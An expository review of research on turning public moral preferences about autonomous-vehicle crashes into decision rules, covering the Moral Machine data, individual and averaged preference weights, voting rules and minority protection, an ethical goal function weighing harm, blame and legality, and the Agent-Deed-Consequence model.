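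Lawfulness, swerving and passenger status still vary. Suppose the sixty per cent put lawfulness first, and in half of the gender dilemmas one group is crossing legally and the other illegally. Their preference for A then decides only the other half of those dilemmas, and the AMCE is (0.6 × 0.5) − 0.4 = −0.10. A visitor who always keeps the car on course reveals no preference about gender, because every dilemma is a choice between staying on course and swerving.

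Opposite preferences can also cancel out. If half of the visitors always spared women and the other half always spared men, the AMCE for gender would be zero although gender decided every choice. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) therefore tests whether a candidate's gender matters to American voters in any way, rather than only on average. The Moral Machine's smallest effects could reflect indifference or disagreement. Awad and colleagues checked for opposing groups by splitting respondents by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and all nine effects kept their direction in every group. Men and women, for example, are therefore unlikely to have opposite preferences on average, but people within each group may still disagree.

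### Who answered

About 2.3 million people contributed decisions, and 492,921 of them completed an optional survey about themselves. Most survey respondents were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The standard error of the age effect is just 0.0008 because the sample is so large, but it measures uncertainty from chance and excludes the error from sampling only people who chose to visit the site.

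The team tested how much this matters for the United States. They divided American respondents by age, gender, income and education into 300 cells, and weighted each cell to match its share in a large census survey. Twenty cells had no respondents, but these cells covered less than 4% of the census sample. After reweighting, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

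This makes it unlikely that the surplus of young men produced the main American results. But reweighting assumes that visitors think like other people of the same age, gender, income and education. A sixty-year-old woman who seeks out a website about self-driving cars may not think like one who has never heard of it, and census data can't correct for that difference. The team did not repeat the reweighting for other countries.

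The worldwide averages also depend on how many people visited from each country. Awad and colleagues considered weighting countries by population or giving them equal weight, which would make Luxembourg count as much as China. They thought each option was defensible but open to criticism, and left the mix of countries as it was. In their view, the sample arguably resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to use driverless cars first. That resemblance is a better reason to use the sample to estimate what buyers will accept than to represent the views of pedestrians, who face the risk whether or not they are interested in the technology.

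### Three clusters of countries

The team also calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. An algorithm then merged countries with similar results step by step, until three large clusters remained:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
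- The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France, and some territories with historical ties to France.

The preferences for the young over the old and for people of higher status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference than others for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed in how they weighed pedestrians against passengers, or people crossing lawfully against people crossing unlawfully. France and Spain belong to different clusters, so a car with separate settings for each cluster would have to change them at the border.

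Most of the differences between the clusters are differences of degree. The effect of age ranges from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across countries, so visitors from the Eastern cluster also favoured the young. The clustering method makes small differences look larger because the team first rescaled each of the nine effects by how much it varies between countries. The effect of staying on course varies by about 0.1 and that of species by about 0.4, but after rescaling both influence the clusters equally.

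The differences between countries are related to culture. When the team divided the countries into nine clusters instead of three and compared these with nine cultural groups from the Inglehart–Welzel map, an established chart of national values, about 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster. The share was much lower for random clusters. Respondents from individualistic countries were also more inclined to save the larger group (a rank correlation of 0.50).

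Respondents in countries with greater income inequality tended to favour executives over homeless people more strongly (a correlation of 0.41). Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car that used its own country's averages would reproduce that country's inequality in its decisions.

### What the team wanted the data for

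Awad and colleagues presented the experiment as the start of a public conversation about how machines should distribute harm. They wanted manufacturers and policymakers to know what people expect, and offered the three strongest preferences as "building blocks" for discussion, even if policymakers reject them. They did not endorse valuing some people above others or suggest that cars should discriminate by any of the site's categories. They wrote that their data should not be "the final word on societal preferences".

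"The Moral Machine Experiment" treats the preference for sparing children as a political fact that governments have to deal with. German ethical rules from 2017 forbid distinctions by age, and the paper does not call for changing them. But it warns that a government that gives children no special status must explain why and expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. It also acknowledges that every dilemma assumed perfect knowledge of who the victims were and whether they would die.

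The paper ends with a more ambitious hope, that people can decide together what is right and make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". To do this, a car would need a rule for weighing one feature against another, such as the age of one victim against the number of others. The nine averages do not contain such a rule, so researchers have to derive one by fitting a model to the individual choices.

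## Estimating each person's weights and combining them by vote

The 2017 driving experiment pooled everyone's choices, but *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used Moral Machine data to estimate separate weights for each respondent. A car can follow only one set of weights, so these must be combined. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a vote among models of the respondents. To save time in an emergency, the system averages the weights beforehand, but the averaged weights can lead to a different decision than the vote would.

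### From characters to features

The website shows twenty characters, and a model could give each its own value, as the obstacle model did with its obstacles. Kim and colleagues instead described the characters by features they share. A girl is female and young, for example, and an elderly woman is female and old. A table of ones and zeros, with 18 rows for the features and 24 columns for the characters and circumstances, records which features apply to which character. The model has three parts:

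features of an outcome = table × number of each character spared

utility of an outcome = sum of (weight × feature)

probability of swerving = logistic function of (utility of swerving − utility of staying)

If swerving spares two elderly men and one elderly woman, the feature "old" has the value 3 and "female" has the value 1. Because characters share features, an answer about a girl also helps estimate how much a respondent values boys and women.

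### Thirteen answers per person

A session contains only two dilemmas about age. If a respondent spares the younger group in both, a larger weight on youth always predicts those choices better, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. But two answers are weak evidence that this person would spare the young every time.

Kim and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people from the same country or culture resemble one another. In their hierarchical model, each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average:

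weights of person i ~ Normal(average weights of the group, covariance matrix of the group)

The covariance matrix records how much the group's weights vary on each feature and which weights tend to rise and fall together. If people who put a high weight on infants also put a high weight on pregnant women, a person's answer about a pregnant woman helps estimate their weight on infants. The program estimates the group's distribution and the individual weights together, so each person's estimate is a compromise between their own answers and the group's average.

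Suppose, for illustration, that the weight on youth averages 1 in a group, with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable weight for the respondent who spared the young twice is then 1.4 instead of infinity. For someone who spared the old twice, it is 0, so the model predicts that this person is equally likely to spare the young or the old. That may be the best forecast after two answers, but the method also makes dissenters look more like the majority than their answers do, so a vote among such models would understate the disagreement.

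To test the model, Kim and colleagues compiled the first 13 answers of 10,000 randomly selected respondents. They worked with samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one value per character, the same for everyone
- one weight per feature, the same for everyone
- separate weights for each person, but no group distribution

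The hierarchical model outperformed all three, and its accuracy rose as the sample grew. The third model did not improve with sample size because it estimated each person's weights without using other people's answers. Response times gave some further support, since people took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50% in 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American respondents. All of this evidence comes from one website, and the team left testing the weights on other kinds of dilemma to later work.

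Kim and colleagues place their weighted sum in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that utilitarians regard utility as valuable in itself, whereas the fitted number only measures what people prefer.

### How the assumed spread changes the weights

In the example, the respondent who spared the old twice has a weight of 0 because the assumed standard deviation is 1. If it were 3, the same two answers would give a weight of −1.7. Statisticians call such an assumption, made before looking at the data, a prior distribution. It matters most when there are few data, as here, with only thirteen answers per person.

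Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, examined these assumptions by refitting Kim's model to the driving data of Faulhaber and colleagues. Kim's team had assumed small standard deviations, so that individuals cluster tightly around the group's average. The model predicted choices significantly better when Sivill used a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows much larger standard deviations. Loosening the assumption about how strongly the weights correlate also improved its predictions. Combining these changes with Student-t distributions, which make extreme individuals more probable than the bell curve does, gave better predictions on one split of the data, but the half-Cauchy version was more consistent across splits.

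The most accurate model also used information from outside the dilemmas. Faulhaber's participants had rated general statements, including one that protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. Sivill centred each person's distribution halfway between the group's average and that person's ratings. Accuracy reached 85.5%, compared with 82% for the original model, though it varied widely between splits of the data.

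Sivill compares the priors by accuracy, which is only part of what matters for a vehicle. Because few people dissent, two priors can predict choices almost equally well and still lead to different estimates of how far a minority is from the average.

### What a weighted sum misses

Kim's model and most others in this field assume that utility is a weighted sum. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, measured how much predictive accuracy is lost by making this assumption. They used 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their benchmark was a neural network, a program that can learn interactions between features without anyone specifying those interactions in advance. They trained every model on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest.

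| Model | What it weighs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Every character counts the same | 57.1% |
| Animals vs. people | One weight for humans, one for animals | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | One weight per character | 73.2% |
| Expanded | Also swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| Neural network | Any combination of these | 77.4% |

Although the last gap is only 1.1 percentage points, the expanded model makes some serious errors in particular dilemmas. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, and swerving would kill a cat crossing legally. About 78% of respondents spared the woman, and the network predicted 80%. The expanded model predicted 41%, so a car that followed it would have killed the woman to save the cat. The model had large penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve, and a weighted sum applies such penalties regardless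 of who or what is in the other lane, whereas most respondents evidently disregarded the traffic signal when the alternative was a cat.

Agrawal and colleagues raised the model's accuracy to 77.1% by adding a term for each of the website's six types of dilemma, such as humans against animals. These terms suit the website better than real roads, where a dilemma may not fit a single type. If the pregnant woman were walking a dog, for example, the dilemma would no longer be purely one of humans against animals, and the extra term would not apply. The model's remaining errors also revealed another exception, in which respondents did not reliably favour humans over animals when all the humans were criminals.

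Even the network mispredicts more than a fifth of the decisions. Much of this error must come from disagreement between respondents. In the case of the woman and the cat, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right about at most 78% of respondents.

### Four steps from answers to a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues turned this disagreement into a vote. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, and their method has four steps:

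1. **Collect.** People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. **Learn.** A program fits a model of each person's preferences to that person's answers.
3. **Summarise.** The program combines the individual models into one, long before any emergency.
4. **Aggregate.** In an emergency, the car uses the summary model to work out how voters would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to the rankings.

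The car is to reach the fourth step only if it cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

For the second step, the team used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which psychologists developed for paired comparisons. It assumes that a person's utility for an outcome fluctuates around a most likely value, the mode utility, in the shape of a bell curve. The mode utility is a weighted sum of the outcome's features. At any moment, the person chooses the outcome that then has the higher utility, which gives

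probability of choosing x over z = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here β is the person's list of weights, and x − z lists the differences between the two outcomes. The dot means that each weight multiplies the matching difference and the results are added up. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which takes the place of the logistic function: Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(3) is 99.9%. The program looks for the weights that maximise

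log-likelihood of β = sum over all answers of log Φ(β · (chosen outcome − rejected outcome))

This function has no false peaks, so a computer can fit a model for each of 1.3 million people in a reasonable time.

In the third step, the program takes the plain average of the 1.3 million lists of weights. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that these averaged weights are the best choice for matching the average of the voters' utilities. They chose that goal because they saw no straightforward way to calculate the ideal summary model, which would reproduce the whole mixture of rankings that the individual models imply.

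### Why the choice of voting rule does not matter

Different voting rules can elect different winners from the same ballots, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the fourth step does not require a controversial choice among them, as long as the rule is monotonic and neutral. Under a monotonic rule, moving an option up in the voters' rankings never turns it from a winner into a loser, or helps a losing rival to win. A neutral rule treats all options alike, whatever their names. Most familiar rules meet both conditions, including plurality and the Borda count. When any such rule is applied to the rankings from the summary model, the option with the highest mode utility wins, either alone or tied for first place.

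The proof compares two options, a and b, where a has the higher mode utility. Both utilities vary equally widely, so each ranking with a above b is at least as common as its counterpart, the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Suppose a monotonic, neutral rule elects b and rejects a. Wherever a ranking with a above b is more common than its counterpart, exchanging a and b in the surplus rankings only moves b up and a down. Because the rule is monotonic, a still loses. But the new set of rankings is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, and b won before, so a neutral rule must now elect a. This contradiction shows that no monotonic, neutral rule can elect b and reject a.

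The car can therefore score each option with the averaged weights and choose the highest, without holding a vote. For the Borda count and a few similar rules, removing a losing option never changes the winner, which avoids some glaring inconsistencies in the car's choices.

### Three voters and one feature

The electorate in this theorem is the summary model, whose rankings can differ from those of the people it summarises. Suppose an option has one more unit of a single feature than the alternative, and three people give that feature weights of +1, +1 and −3. The average weight is −1/3, so the summary model gives the option a 37% chance of being preferred, and every monotonic and neutral rule rejects it. The three people would choose it with probabilities of 84%, 84% and 0.1%, which average 56%. If they voted, they would most likely accept it by two to one.

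Fitting one weight to their pooled answers, as the 2017 driving experiment did, would give about +0.15, and the model would also accept the option. The sign of the weight for the same three people therefore depends on whether the researcher combines their answers or their weights.

A Thurstone-Mosteller weight measures how consistently someone chooses, not how much they stand to gain or lose. If it measured gains and losses, there would be a serious argument for averaging, because the third person's loss of 3 would exceed the others' combined gain of 2 and a utilitarian would reject the option too. But a weight of −3 means that a person rejects the option about 999 times in 1,000, and a weight of −3.7 means about 9,999 times in 10,000. No survey of ordinary length could tell the two apart, yet replacing −3 with −3.7 would move the average from −0.33 to −0.57. Someone who cares deeply but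 answers carelessly gets small weights and therefore little influence on the average.

Noothigattu and colleagues write of a kidney allocation study that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. But in their own averaging, they also treat numbers that describe choice probabilities as amounts of value.

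### What the 98.2% agreement measures

The team checked how often the shortcut changes the result. In 3,000 test cases, they sampled rankings from the voters' individual models, applied the Borda count, and compared the winner with the summary model's choice. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten, so conflicts like the one between the three voters are rare among the fitted models. But both results depend on those models, so they could match and still differ from what the voters would collectively choose. The team could not check for this because nobody knew the voters' true collective choice.

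Each visitor gave only about 14 answers, but the model has 23 features, so some set of weights almost always fits every answer. Doubling those weights improves the fit, so, as with the two age dilemmas, there is no finite best estimate. The size of a person's weights therefore depends on when the program stops or on some added constraint, and that size determines the person's influence on the average.

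One of the features is also redundant, because the total number of characters is the sum of the counts of the twenty character types. Adding 1 to the total's weight and subtracting 1 from the weight of each type changes no score, so even unlimited answers could not determine these weights separately. This does not affect the car's decisions, but a regulator could not learn the value of one additional life from a single weight.

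In simulations with known weights, the learned weights led to the same winner as the true ones in 84.3% of cases when there were ten features and 20 voters who each gave 30 answers. With twenty features, the figure fell to 74.6%. The Moral Machine has more than twenty features and half as many answers per person.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out over many voters. The simulations partly support this, as increasing the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%. But systematic errors, such as inflated weights for people who happened to answer consistently, do not cancel out. The team suggests Kim's group distribution as one remedy, and longer surveys are another. In a related project on distributing donated food, many participants answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted about 90% of their choices.

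### How a minority fares under averaged weights

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed how averaging affects a minority whose weights differ from everyone else's. Their model has two groups, each made up of people with identical weights. They scale each person's weight vector to the same length, so nobody gains influence by having larger numbers. In the example of the three voters, this scaling would turn −3 into −1, and the majority would win.

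A list of weights can be pictured as an arrow, and the angle between two arrows shows how much two groups disagree. At 0 degrees they agree on everything, and at 180 degrees on nothing. Feffer and colleagues look only at dilemmas that divide the groups, and assume that the differences between options point in all directions equally often. One might expect a minority of 30% to prevail in 30% of these disputes. Under their assumptions, it prevails in:

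- 29.6% of disputes if the angle is 30 degrees
- 26% if it is 90 degrees
- 13% if it is 150 degrees
- none if it is 180 degrees

The minority's share of the decisions therefore shrinks as the disagreement grows.

The minority does even worse if people misreport their weights to influence the result. A minority of 30% can pull the average at most 25 degrees away from whatever the majority reports. The majority can respond by reporting weights 25 degrees beyond its true ones, on the far side from the minority, which brings the average back to the majority's true weights. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable state, in which neither can gain by changing its report. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, no stable state exists. Misreporting is a bigger problem for an official poll whose rules everyone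 knows than for the existing Moral Machine data, since few visitors to that site are likely to have been trying to influence how future cars behave.

Feffer and colleagues considered two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship applies the weights of one person picked at random. It also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives the minority a chance of deciding equal to its share of the group. Critics object that it leaves important decisions to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked.

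### Repairs that keep one set of weights

A fixed set of weights can do better than the plain average. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with the angular mean, the arrow with the smallest total of squared angles to everyone's arrows. With a 30% minority at 150 degrees from the majority, the plain average lies 19 degrees from the majority's arrow. The angular mean lies 45 degrees from it, or 30% of the way to the minority's arrow, so the minority prevails in 30% of disputes. Baharav and colleagues proved that, for any number of groups, each group agrees in the long run with the resulting rankings on at least its population share of all comparisons, again assuming that options differ in all directions equally often.

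They tested the rule on the Moral Machine weights of 137 countries. The countries' arrows were only 21 degrees apart on average, and the plain average and the angular mean differed by 0.03 degrees. The worst-served country agreed with about 81% of the comparisons under either rule. The rules diverged only when the team kept just the two features that produced the most disagreement. The worst-served country then agreed with 0.3% of comparisons under the plain average and 1.4% under the angular mean. The second figure satisfies the guarantee, which entitles one country in 137 to only 0.7%.

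A voting rule that adjusts to each new batch of ten options raised the figure to about 22% by reducing the influence of voters who had already got their way. A car that has to choose between two outcomes can only balance its decisions over many crashes, because it cannot share out a single decision in this way.

Countries can have similar weights even when their people disagree, because a country's weights combine those of its respondents. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted weights to individual Moral Machine participants and found that their preferences differed in direction as well as strength. Some of this disagreement may be noise from short questionnaires, but it suggests that the near-agreement between countries hides real conflicts within them.

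The team includes Ariel Procaccia, who also worked on the 2017 voting system. They show that a single set of weights can reproduce the results of random dictatorship, or come arbitrarily close, if the system chooses at random with the probabilities that the weights imply, so no lottery among people is needed. They also find that random dictatorship does badly when, as in the case of the three voters, a majority with a weak preference faces a minority with a very strong one. It then mostly follows the majority, and the loss in total welfare can be almost complete. This pattern was not typical of the data they studied, and in the Moral Machine data random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

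Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a minimum level of welfare for every respondent, where welfare means how well the decisions match that respondent's own weights. The system maximises total welfare subject to this minimum, which amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. For a vehicle, the minimum would protect people from having their views constantly overruled, but it would not make anyone less likely to be hit.

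*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* gives minorities a veto instead. Its voters do not choose the car's policy directly. They determine which policies are acceptable, and someone else picks from those that remain. Under the rule the paper favours, a policy needs the approval of at least half the voters, and a minority that rejects everything the majority likes can still block a share of the possible policies:

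share a minority can block = size of the minority / size of the rest

Thirty of the 137 countries could block the 28% of policies they like least. In all 60 tests with Moral Machine weights, at least one of the 100 candidate policies had every country's approval. But the team generated these approvals from the fitted weights, for instance by counting each country's highest-scoring policies as approved, and nobody had asked the respondents which policies they would reject.

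## Measuring the weight of harm, blame and lawfulness

Besides who the victims are, a vehicle has to weigh how badly they are hurt, who caused the danger, and whether the car breaks the law to avoid a crash. The Moral Machine provides little data on these factors, because its victims always die and the only legal factor it varies is how pedestrians cross the road. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked people to trade these factors off against one another. They turned the answers into an ethical goal function, a utility function meant to represent a society's moral preferences.

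### Augmented utilitarianism

Aliman and Kester (2019) developed the theory behind the function in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*. They were concerned that advanced AI might reach a goal in a way nobody intended. For example, a system told to make all people happy might kill everyone, since no unhappy people would then be left. They attribute such failures partly to utility functions that score only the outcome, as classical utilitarianism does, and ignore how people feel about the way it came about.

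In augmented utilitarianism, utility depends on the whole sequence of events and on the person judging it. A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), writes this as

U_x(s, a, s′)

where s is the starting situation, a the action, s′ the outcome and x the person who judges. A death that follows from running a red light can therefore score differently from the same death after lawful driving.

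Aliman and Kester call their framework non-normative. It describes what a society should want a machine to do if the society wants to maximise utility by its own definition, and leaves open whether the society should want that. The companion paper notes that nobody had yet specified how to combine different people's functions. Gros and colleagues do this in the simplest way, by fitting one model to everyone's pooled answers, as the 2017 driving experiment did.

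### Six attributes and 24 choices

The team recruited 89 people with posters and announcements at a Dutch university and excluded two who failed checks for attention and consistency. Most were students aged 18 to 24, and only 8% travelled mainly by car. Each answered 24 tasks in a discrete choice experiment. A task described two possible actions of an AV in words and also offered "no choice". The actions differed in six attributes, each with four levels:

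- **Physical harm:** none, minor injury, severe injury or death
- **Psychological harm:** from no distress to severe trauma
- **Moral responsibility:** whether the victim ran onto the road without looking, was distracted, was on a crosswalk, or was pushed
- **Fair innings:** how much of a full life the victim has had, from a child to someone over 80
- **Legality of the car's action:** fully legal, a minor infraction such as briefly entering a bus lane, a moderate one such as speeding, or a severe one such as running a red light
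- **Environmental harm:** from minimal to high

The first five attributes scored highest in the team's earlier studies of what people consider relevant, and participants in those studies suggested the sixth. The number of victims is not among the six, so a car can't use the function to choose between hitting one person and hitting two. The function does, however, separate the victim's blame from the car's lawfulness.

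The team expected people to avoid severe physical harm regardless of the other attributes, so participants never had to choose between a severe harm and a mild one. Both actions led to severe injury or death in the 12 "critical" tasks, and to minor injury or no harm in the 18 "non-critical" tasks. Each participant saw 24 of the 30 tasks.

### A rule first, weights second

The goal function G compares harm groups before it compares anything else. H is the harm group of an option, and U_NC and U_C are the utilities for non-critical and critical situations:

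- If H(A) and H(B) differ, G selects the option with less severe harm.
- If both options are non-critical, G selects the one with the higher U_NC.
- If both options are critical, G selects the one with the higher U_C.

The rule about harm groups reflects answers from a pilot study with ten participants. The main experiment could not test it because its tasks never mixed the groups.

Each utility is the sum of one coefficient per attribute. To estimate the coefficients, the team used a multinomial logit model, which extends the logistic function to more than two options:

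probability of choosing A = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(no choice))

If "no choice" is left aside, this is the ordinary logistic function of the difference between U(A) and U(B). The team estimated the two sets of coefficients separately, from 837 critical and 1,251 non-critical answers. These are the main ones:

| Attribute level | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| No physical harm | – | 1.09 |
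| Minor injury | – | −0.03 |
| Severe injury | 0.45 | – |
| Death | −0.70 | – |
| Moderate distress | −0.99 | −0.53 |
| Severe trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim fully responsible | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Victim partly responsible | −1.40 | −0.34 |
| Victim not responsible | −1.89 | −0.72 |
| Victim pushed onto the road | −1.47 | −0.91 |
| Victim over 80 | 0.00 | −0.48 |
| Victim aged 50–70 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
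| Victim aged 20–49 | −1.77 | −0.63 |
| Victim a child | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Car's action fully legal | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Minor infraction | −1.71 | −0.58 |
| Moderate infraction | −1.24 | −0.65 |
| Severe violation | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 |

### A lawful death or an unlawful injury

Suppose a car can stay within the law and kill someone, or run a red light and injure that person severely instead. Everything else is equal. To three decimals, the coefficients for injury and death are 0.455 and −0.697, so the utilities are:

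lawful death = −0.697 + 0 = −0.697

injury with a severe violation = 0.455 − 1.87 = −1.415

The lawful death has the higher utility, so a car using this function would kill the person. The harm rule doesn't prevent this, because severe injury and death belong to the same group. The car wouldn't even briefly enter a bus lane to save the person's life, because a minor infraction lowers utility by 1.71, while the gap between death and severe injury is only 1.15. Blame has a similar effect, in that the car would kill someone who ran onto the road without looking to avoid severely injuring someone on a crosswalk.

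The same car would not break the law to prevent a death, but in non-critical situations it would run a red light to spare someone a small fracture. In those situations, avoiding the fracture is worth 1.12, slightly more than the 1.01 difference between a severe violation and a fully legal action.

The participants probably did not want this. When the team asked which attributes a vehicle should always consider, every participant named physical harm but only 13% named legality, and 21% said legality should never count. This conflict is large enough to cast doubt on the coefficients, even though people do not always choose by the principles they state.

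### How the estimates can go wrong

Researchers usually fix one level of each attribute at zero and measure the others against it. For physical harm, the natural baseline would be "no harm", but that level never appears in a critical task, so a positive coefficient for severe injury does not mean that people like injuries. As with the obstacle values from the 2017 driving experiment, only the difference between the coefficients for injury and death is meaningful.

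For four other attributes, the paper states that the first level has a value of zero because it is the baseline. Yet it reports standard errors for these zeros, and a fixed value has none. The stated total of 23 parameters also fits only if the program estimated all 20 levels in the critical model, plus a constant for each of the three options. In the non-critical model, the first levels aren't zero. A designer would have to find out how the zeros arose, because the result depends on them. If the value of "fully legal" were −0.80 instead of zero, a severe violation would lower an option's score by 1.07 rather than 1.87, and the car would break the law to save the life.

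The experiment also had too few tasks. People's choices between the two actions in 12 critical tasks give 12 percentages, which are not enough to determine the 14 differences between levels of the six attributes. The "no choice" answers add some information, but there were only 72 of them in the whole experiment. The remedy is more tasks, because recruiting more participants would only make the existing 12 percentages more precise.

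With so few tasks, the effects of different attributes are also hard to separate. In the critical model, the estimates for 13 pairs of coefficients had correlations above 0.8 in absolute value, so the data determine some combination of the two coefficients more precisely than either one alone. Pilot participants had found it incoherent to read about a severe injury or death with little distress, so critical tasks included only moderate distress or severe trauma. If deaths often came with severe trauma, the model may have attributed part of what people dislike about a death to trauma. A lawful death with severe trauma is 1.70 worse than a lawful injury with moderate distress. This difference is almost exactly the same size as the effect of a minor infraction, but still smaller than the effect of a severe one.

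Some coefficients are out of order, which is another reason for caution. A minor infraction carries a larger penalty than a moderate one, and a victim aged 20 to 49 has more weight than a child, contrary to the results of the driving experiments and the Moral Machine. The standard errors for these two age groups are above 0.6, so chance could easily explain their reversed order.

Before using such a function, a designer should refit it with one true baseline per attribute and calculate the uncertainty of each difference that matters. For the difference between a severe violation and a fully legal action, the printed standard errors would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.8 if the two estimates were independent. That interval includes 1.15, the difference between injury and death, so the data may not be enough to tell which difference matters more. The most direct check is to show people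 the lawful death and the unlawful injury side by side and ask which they would choose.

### What 63.8% accuracy means

Gros and colleagues noticed the correlations and removed or merged the most troublesome levels, which left about 14 parameters per model. In five-fold cross-validation, these reduced models predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, ranging from 57.5% to 66.6% across the five folds. The 63.8% accuracy does not apply to the full models, whose coefficients are in the table above.

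Each task offered three answers, but the team excluded the 3.4% of responses that were "no choice" and tested only whether the models could predict the choice between A and B. Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time, and the models did about 14 percentage points better.

As in the Moral Machine data, disagreement between participants limits a model's accuracy. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. They obtained 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. If people chose A and B about equally often, this value implies that predicting the majority's answer to each task would match a participant's choice roughly 65% to 77% of the time. The goal function was no more accurate than this.

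The reason for estimating weights is that a list would be useless in a new situation, but the test did not include new situations. The sizes of the five parts show that the team split the data by individual answers, not by task or participant, so the models had almost certainly been fitted to other people's answers to every task in the test. Leaving whole tasks out of the fitting would show whether the weights carry over to situations that nobody has judged.

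The team also reports a measure of fit, McFadden's rho-squared, of 0.43 for the full critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical one. These figures look strong partly because the baseline model assigns equal probability to all three answers. Accounting only for how rarely people pick "no choice" would already give about 0.25.

### Updating the weights

The team calls its function a first step and proposes to improve it through a Socio-Technological Feedback (SOTEF) Loop. The loop has four connected parts. Governance sets legal and moral limits, design turns public preferences into rules of behaviour, development builds and tests the system, and operation adapts it to conditions on the road and feeds experience back to the other three.

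Next, the team wants to show people simulations of the car's decisions and the reasons for them, such as which attributes took priority. If participants keep objecting to decisions about legality, for example, the team could add an interaction so that an infraction counts for less when a life is at stake. Researchers in other countries could repeat the experiment and use their own weights.

The loop could correct the preference for a lawful death only if someone noticed it. Six attributes with four levels each allow 4,096 descriptions of an action and more than eight million pairs, and participants can judge only a few of them. Designers would have to search the function for strange trade-offs themselves and include those in the simulations. Low agreement is harder to fix with feedback, because when participants disagree, someone must still decide whose objection changes the weights. Gros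 and colleagues suggest looking for subgroups with similar values and giving each its own goal function, but this would bring back the problem of combining different groups' values.

### Judging the driver, the deed and the outcome

Another group of researchers studies ordinary driving instead of crashes. They use the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which Dubljević and Racine proposed in 2014. According to this model, people judge a situation by evaluating the character and intentions of the person who acts (the agent), whether the action follows the rules (the deed), and how it turns out (the consequences). These are the main concerns of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, respectively. Dubljević's *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) suggested building AVs around all three rather than a single theory such as utilitarianism.

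Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) first tested the model on traffic stories in *Morality on the road*, with 274 philosophers. In one story, a parent is late driving a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. Participants rated how acceptable the parent's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Across this and a second story, obeying the rules raised the rating by 2.7 points, more than good character or a good outcome did.

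The components did not add up. In the school story, an abusive parent who broke the rule scored 2.9. Good character alone raised this to 4.6 and obeying the rule alone to 4.7, so a weighted sum would predict 6.4 for a caring parent who obeyed the rule. The actual score was 7.8. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, which applied the same model to office life, found a more extreme pattern, in which neither the person's intentions nor the outcome seemed to affect the judgment when the deed was bad. A vehicle that added up three separate scores would miss such effects.

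The philosophers' preferred ethical theory made no measurable difference to how they weighed the components. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Dubljević concluded that "we can generalize the findings" and saw great potential for training AI. However, the version using the second story, about taking a cat to the vet, explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings, and the team retested its hypotheses on the school story alone.

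### Virtual traffic scenes

The group repeated the test on a larger scale in *Goodness behind a wheel*, this time with computer-generated scenes. In the first of two studies, 457 professional ethicists each rated one version of the school story and one of the cat story. About half read the stories and the rest watched them as video clips. In the second study, 146 students sat in a room with a 360-degree screen and rated 15 clips. These included three new stories, one of them about a driver who has to make way for an ambulance on a narrow mountain road.

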